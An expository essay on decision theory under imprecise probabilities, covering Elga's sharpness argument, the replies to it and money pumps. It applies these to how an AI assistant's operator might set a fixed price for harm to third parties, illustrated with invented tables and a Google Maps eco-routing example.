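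Under another proposal, the person plans to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Under a third, refusing both bets is wrong, though neither refusal is wrong by itself. Elga answers both proposals with an imaginary person called Sally, who cares only about money. When she is offered Bet B, its consequences for her are the same whether or not she was ever offered Bet A, so the earlier offer gives her no reason to treat Bet B differently.

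For the assistant, too, paying $60 on Tuesday avoids one unit of harm whatever happened on Monday. This is a good objection to having an assistant decide what to pay by looking at its past choices. It doesn't apply to an operator who sets a price of $100 per unit of harm before either day, because at that price the $60 is worth paying even if Monday's choice never came up.

### Which replies work for prices

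Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga evaluates Bet A as if Bet B were not coming. Under the worst-case rule with a range of 10% to 80%, someone who has accepted Bet A will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone has an expected value as low as −$5. Someone who has refused Bet A will also refuse Bet B, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the worst-case rule requires accepting it at the start.

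Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* also defends the worst-case rule, and Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) concedes that the rule escapes the argument. Chandler proves that it does for someone who is certain that they will later choose rationally, keep the same opinion about H, and remember the first choice. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow even such a person to refuse twice.

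This reply helps an assistant only if it can predict the second offer, and few assistants can predict next week's requests, let alone those of a million users. If the assistant knows about both offers on Monday, then under the worst-case rule it accepts them together for a certain gain of $80. If Tuesday's offer is a surprise, and the assistant measures harm from what would happen if it declined, then under the same rule it refuses both.

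The assistant can avoid this without foresight by applying the worst-case rule to the running total of all its choices, measured from one fixed baseline. As long as the total harm is above zero, each extra unit of harm lowers the worst-case score by $150 and each unit avoided raises it by $150. The assistant then pays on both days, and its choices are consistent because they use the same price, $150.

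Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, challenge Elga's standard of rationality. They argue that someone deciding about Bet B needs to know what is best now, and can't use the fact that another sequence of choices would have turned out better. They also argue that Bet A is relevant to Bet B, since both depend on H and holding one can make the other more or less attractive.

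This seems a reasonable defence of a person who faces a few hard choices, though someone told about both bets in advance could easily have foreseen the loss. It is a weaker defence of an operator, who writes the assistant's rule before the first choice and can compare whole sequences. The operator can be what Kikuti and colleagues call "resolute", comparing complete strategies at the start and sticking to the best one. They prefer a "consequentialist" approach, which reconsiders at each step, partly because a decision maker with limited resources can't compare every strategy. But a harm price makes that comparison unnecessary, because the one number is a complete strategy that covers even requests nobody has thought of yet.

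Some philosophers have looked for rules that keep the range but prevent the loss. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) discusses Sarah Moss's proposal that a person "identifies with" one probability in the range, acts on it, and only rarely switches to another. No single probability recommends refusing both of Elga's bets, so a person who uses the same probability for both will accept at least one. An assistant that works with a price of $100 until someone revises it follows much the same rule.

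Bradley objects that this loses one of the main attractions of imprecise probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they like to know their chances. Someone who sticks to one probability can't have both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

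An assistant that uses a single price has an equivalent loss. It has no reason to favour an option just because its score varies less with the price, so it would never choose Mixed. Whether this matters depends on whether people want protection on each trip or good results overall. For a rule that covers a million trips, good results overall seem more important.

### Another way to lose money for nothing

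Another problem for the worst-case rule is the money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to give up what they could have kept for free. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that people who prefer known chances can lose money for nothing in this way, even if they can rank every pair of options.

Suppose a woman prefers a $100 ticket on a fair coin landing heads to one on a red ball coming from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. She also prefers tails to black. Now she learns whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket win in exactly the same cases. If they don't, the red ticket wins when the coin lands tails, and she may well see nothing to choose between heads and tails. Either way, her reason for preferring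 heads to red has gone. (If she does favour one side of the coin after a mismatch, a similar argument works with one of the two pairs of tickets.)

She starts with a heads ticket that carries a small penalty. She can accept a second small penalty now to keep the ticket for good, or wait, learn whether the coin and the ball match, and then decide whether to swap it for a red ticket with no penalty. She knows she would swap after finding out. Right now she thinks the red ticket is worse than a heads ticket with both penalties, so she accepts the second penalty. But she could have kept her original ticket without it by waiting and then declining to swap.

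In effect, she pays to avoid information. Elga had already noted in 2012 that the worst-case rule sometimes requires this. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that being open to a money pump doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational, and many people never meet anyone who runs one. An assistant that deals with thousands of sellers is more exposed, because a seller who finds the weakness can exploit it repeatedly. With a fixed harm price, the price no longer causes this problem, because the assistant ranks options by expected score.

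### The price inside each default

Most defaults don't include an explicit price for harm, but many imply one. For two options, we can find it by working out how much the user must benefit per unit of harm before the default selects the more harmful option.

| Default for unsettled choices | Implied harm price |
|---|---|
| Favour the user | $50 |
| Favour third parties | $150 |
| Keep the status quo, starting from the cleaner option | $150 |
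| Keep the status quo, starting from the more harmful option | $50 |
| Smallest possible regret | $100 |
| Flip a coin | none |

When harm is measured from the cleaner option, favouring the user is the same as applying the best-case rule, and favouring third parties is the same as applying the worst-case rule. When there are only two options, the regret rule makes the same choice as the midpoint, as it did for P and Q.

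Keeping the status quo implies one of the two extreme prices, depending on which ticket the traveller has, so it isn't a neutral default. A traveller with a Slow ticket switches to Fast only if Fast is better at every price in the range, so it must be worth more than $1,500. A traveller with a Fast ticket keeps it unless it is worth less than $500. Suppose the first traveller values Fast at $1,400 and the second values it at $600. Under the default, both keep their tickets. If they swapped, the total harm would be the same and the total benefit would be $800 higher. The Monday and Tuesday example has the same problem, with one unit instead of 10 and two days instead of two people.

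A coin flip has no implied price because its result doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. The coin is as likely to pick Fast for the traveller who values it at $600 as for the one who values it at $1,400.

The differences add up over many choices. Suppose an assistant makes a million unsettled choices a year. In each, the more harmful option does one extra unit of harm and gives the user an extra benefit that is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 to $150. The totals below are relative to always choosing the less harmful option.

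| Default | Extra harm (units) | Benefit to users | Score at λ = 50 | Score at λ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the user | 1,000,000 | $100m | $50m | −$50m |
| Favour third parties | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed price of $100 | 500,000 | $62.5m | $37.5m | −$12.5m |
| Flip a coin | 500,000 | $50m | $25m | −$25m |

The fixed price and the coin flip do equal harm, but the fixed price gives users $12.5 million more, because it allows the harm only where the benefit is above $100. The fixed price is therefore better here, whatever the right price of harm is. Keeping the status quo gives the same totals as the coin flip if half the users start from the harmful option and their starting points are unrelated to how much they benefit.

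The first two rows, by contrast, are each the best of the four at one end of the range, and they differ by a million units of harm and $100 million in benefits. Favouring the user on one trip is a small courtesy that disturbs the neighbours little. When one company does this for everyone, it is setting a policy on how much noise a city will hear, and the choice should be scrutinised as a policy.

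If the right price is $150, the fixed price of $100 falls $12.5 million short of the best result, and favouring the user falls $50 million short. In this example the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. The midpoint is therefore a fairly safe choice for an operator who does not know which end of the range is closer to the right price.

### Choosing in two stages

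A default should apply only to options that have passed a test such as E-admissibility. Otherwise, a traveller who flips a coin could end up booking Fast-with-fee, and one who follows a rule of keeping the status quo could stay with that option indefinitely.

Levi's own theory has two stages of this kind. The first keeps only the E-admissible options, and the second applies further conditions that depend on the person's values. One such condition is a security criterion, which picks the remaining option with the best worst case.

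For the trip, E-admissibility leaves Fast and Slow, and security then picks Slow if harm is measured from Slow. The order of the stages matters. With harm measured from Mixed, the worst-case rule alone picks Mixed, which scores 400 at every price. If E-admissibility comes first, it removes Mixed, and Fast and Slow tie because each could score as little as 250.

Security after E-admissibility still depends on the baseline from which harm is measured, as the worst-case rule does. If the assistant measures harm from the cleanest option every time, it will always use $150 to decide between two options. If it measures from the current booking, the second stage keeps the status quo, with the resulting waste. The operator should therefore fix the baseline for all choices together.

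Elga notes that Levi's theory lets a person refuse both bets unless the second stage adds a condition that rules this out, and that Levi accepts this. Levi sees no obligation to use the same probability in two different decisions and thinks that requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid. That is a fair point about a person who is still thinking, but an assistant doesn't become more open-minded by paying $140 one day and refusing to pay $60 the next, and the user whose money it spends gains nothing from the flexibility. According to Elga, some versions of the security rule require the person to accept at least one bet, so a two-stage theory can avoid the loss if its second stage is strict enough.

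If the second stage uses a fixed price inside the range, the first stage is redundant, because whatever is best at $100 is best at some price in the range. The operator may still want to run the first stage to see which choices depended on the default and might be worth asking the user about.

### Is one fixed price false precision?

The case for a fixed price is that it prevents waste, works without foresight and takes almost no computing. The objection is that the only reason to use a range was that nobody could defend one number.

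Elga makes this objection to the rule of acting on the middle of a range of probabilities. Under that rule, someone whose probability for H runs from 10% to 80% would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. It is as strange for the evidence to require that exact price as it is for it to require a probability of exactly 45%. Elga later added a correction from Moss, who found that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet like someone with an exact probability. This complication doesn't arise for a single price range, because the middle of an option's range of scores is always its score at the middle price. The midpoint rule therefore gives the same answers as using the middle price of $100.

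Elga's objection works against anyone who claims that the evidence singles out $100. An operator can choose $100 without making that claim, because any price in the range would be acceptable as long as the assistant uses the same one each time. Similarly, a council can set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour because drivers need a number, without claiming that 29 is safe and 31 is dangerous.

However, a number tends to gain authority with use. A few years on, someone will cite the $100 as what a unit of harm is worth, and the range it came from will be hard to find. The American working group on carbon guarded against this by asking agencies to repeat their analysis at three values besides the central one. An operator could likewise publish the range next to the price and report how many of the year's choices would have changed at $50 and at $150.

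The range also remains useful for large decisions. If one booking does 10,000 extra units of harm, a price that is wrong by $50 per unit could cost up to $500,000, so it is well worth consulting someone. A default meant for small choices shouldn't settle a large one just because it covers both.

New evidence should be able to change the price. Suppose the price is $100, and in May the assistant refuses to pay $120 to avoid a unit of harm. A survey of residents then narrows the range to $110–$150, so $100 is no longer defensible. If the operator moves the price to $130, the assistant will pay $125 to avoid a unit of harm in July. That is $5 more than avoiding a unit would have cost in May, but nobody could have known this in May. Elga's argument doesn't rule out this pair of choices, because it applies only to people whose opinion stays the same.

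If the survey had narrowed the range to $90–$140 instead, the operator could leave the price alone, since $100 would still be inside it. Frequent small adjustments bring back some of the waste without improving accuracy much. Changing the price because an important customer complained is worse, because it lets whoever complains loudest decide how much harm other people have to put up with.

### Google Maps

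Google Maps has to make such a choice each time the most fuel-efficient route isn't the fastest. According to Google, the app recommends the efficient route when the arrival time is roughly the same. If the saving is too small, or the drive takes significantly longer, the app shows the relative savings so that drivers can compare the routes. Drivers who turn the preference off get the fastest route, with a green leaf marking the most efficient alternative.

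This approach applies a default to close calls and defers on the rest. But "close" here refers mainly to arrival times, and two routes with similar arrival times can have quite different scores. A break-even rule would compare the driver's net cost with the emissions avoided.

Suppose a driver values time at $15 an hour, petrol costs $1.50 a litre, and burning a litre emits 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide. Here are three invented alternatives to the fastest route:

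| Route | Extra time | Fuel saved | Net cost to driver | Break-even price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 2 minutes | 0.1 litres | $0.35 | about $1,520 |
| Valley road | 8 minutes | 1 litre | $0.50 | about $220 |
| Level road | 2 minutes | 0.4 litres | −$0.10 | none |

At a carbon price of $300 per tonne, a break-even rule would recommend the valley road, which avoids carbon at $220 per tonne, and reject the back road, which avoids it at $1,520. A closeness rule could easily do the opposite, unless it treats a saving of 0.1 litres as too small. Doing the opposite would be the same mistake as paying $140 and refusing to pay $60.

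The level road is the better choice even without a carbon price, because the fuel it saves is worth more to the driver than the two minutes. Saved fuel belongs in B, as a benefit to the user, and only the emissions belong in H. An assistant that ignored the driver's fuel bill would overstate the sacrifice and might treat a settled choice as unsettled. The fuel savings also mean that a driver who accepts the efficient route may be saving money without expressing any view about the climate.

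The closeness rule does have advantages. It works without an estimate of how much a driver's time is worth. For someone who values their time at $60 an hour, the valley road's break-even price rises from about $220 to more than $2,800 per tonne, so an app that assumed $15 would send that driver down the wrong road. Drivers can easily understand "about the same arrival time", and the rule limits how much any of them can lose. Someone who arrives eight minutes late because of an app's carbon price may turn the feature off, which would end its carbon savings on all of that driver's trips.

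A mixed rule could keep most of these advantages. The app might recommend the efficient route if it adds no more than five minutes and passes a break-even test using a low estimate of the carbon price and a high estimate of the value of time. Otherwise, the app would show the comparison as it does now.

The estimate of harm contains a default too. If drivers don't say what kind of engine they have, Google assumes petrol in most regions. Hybrids and electric cars do relatively well in stop-and-go traffic and on hills, and diesels do best on motorways, so the most efficient route for a petrol car may be less efficient than another route for one of these cars.

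### When users leave a default alone

People may leave a default alone because they like it, but also because they never noticed it or because changing it isn't worth the effort. The operator's choice of default would matter much less if every user changed the ones they disliked.

If the assistant books a traveller on Slow, the traveller loses something worth $1,000 and will notice by the day of the trip. A slightly later delivery, or a route that takes two minutes longer, is much easier to miss. An assistant is also least likely to ask about such small choices.

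An operator therefore can't infer much from users keeping a default. If an assistant's default price is $100 and nine in ten users leave it unchanged, the operator learns very little about whether those users think $100 is right, and nothing about what the neighbours think.
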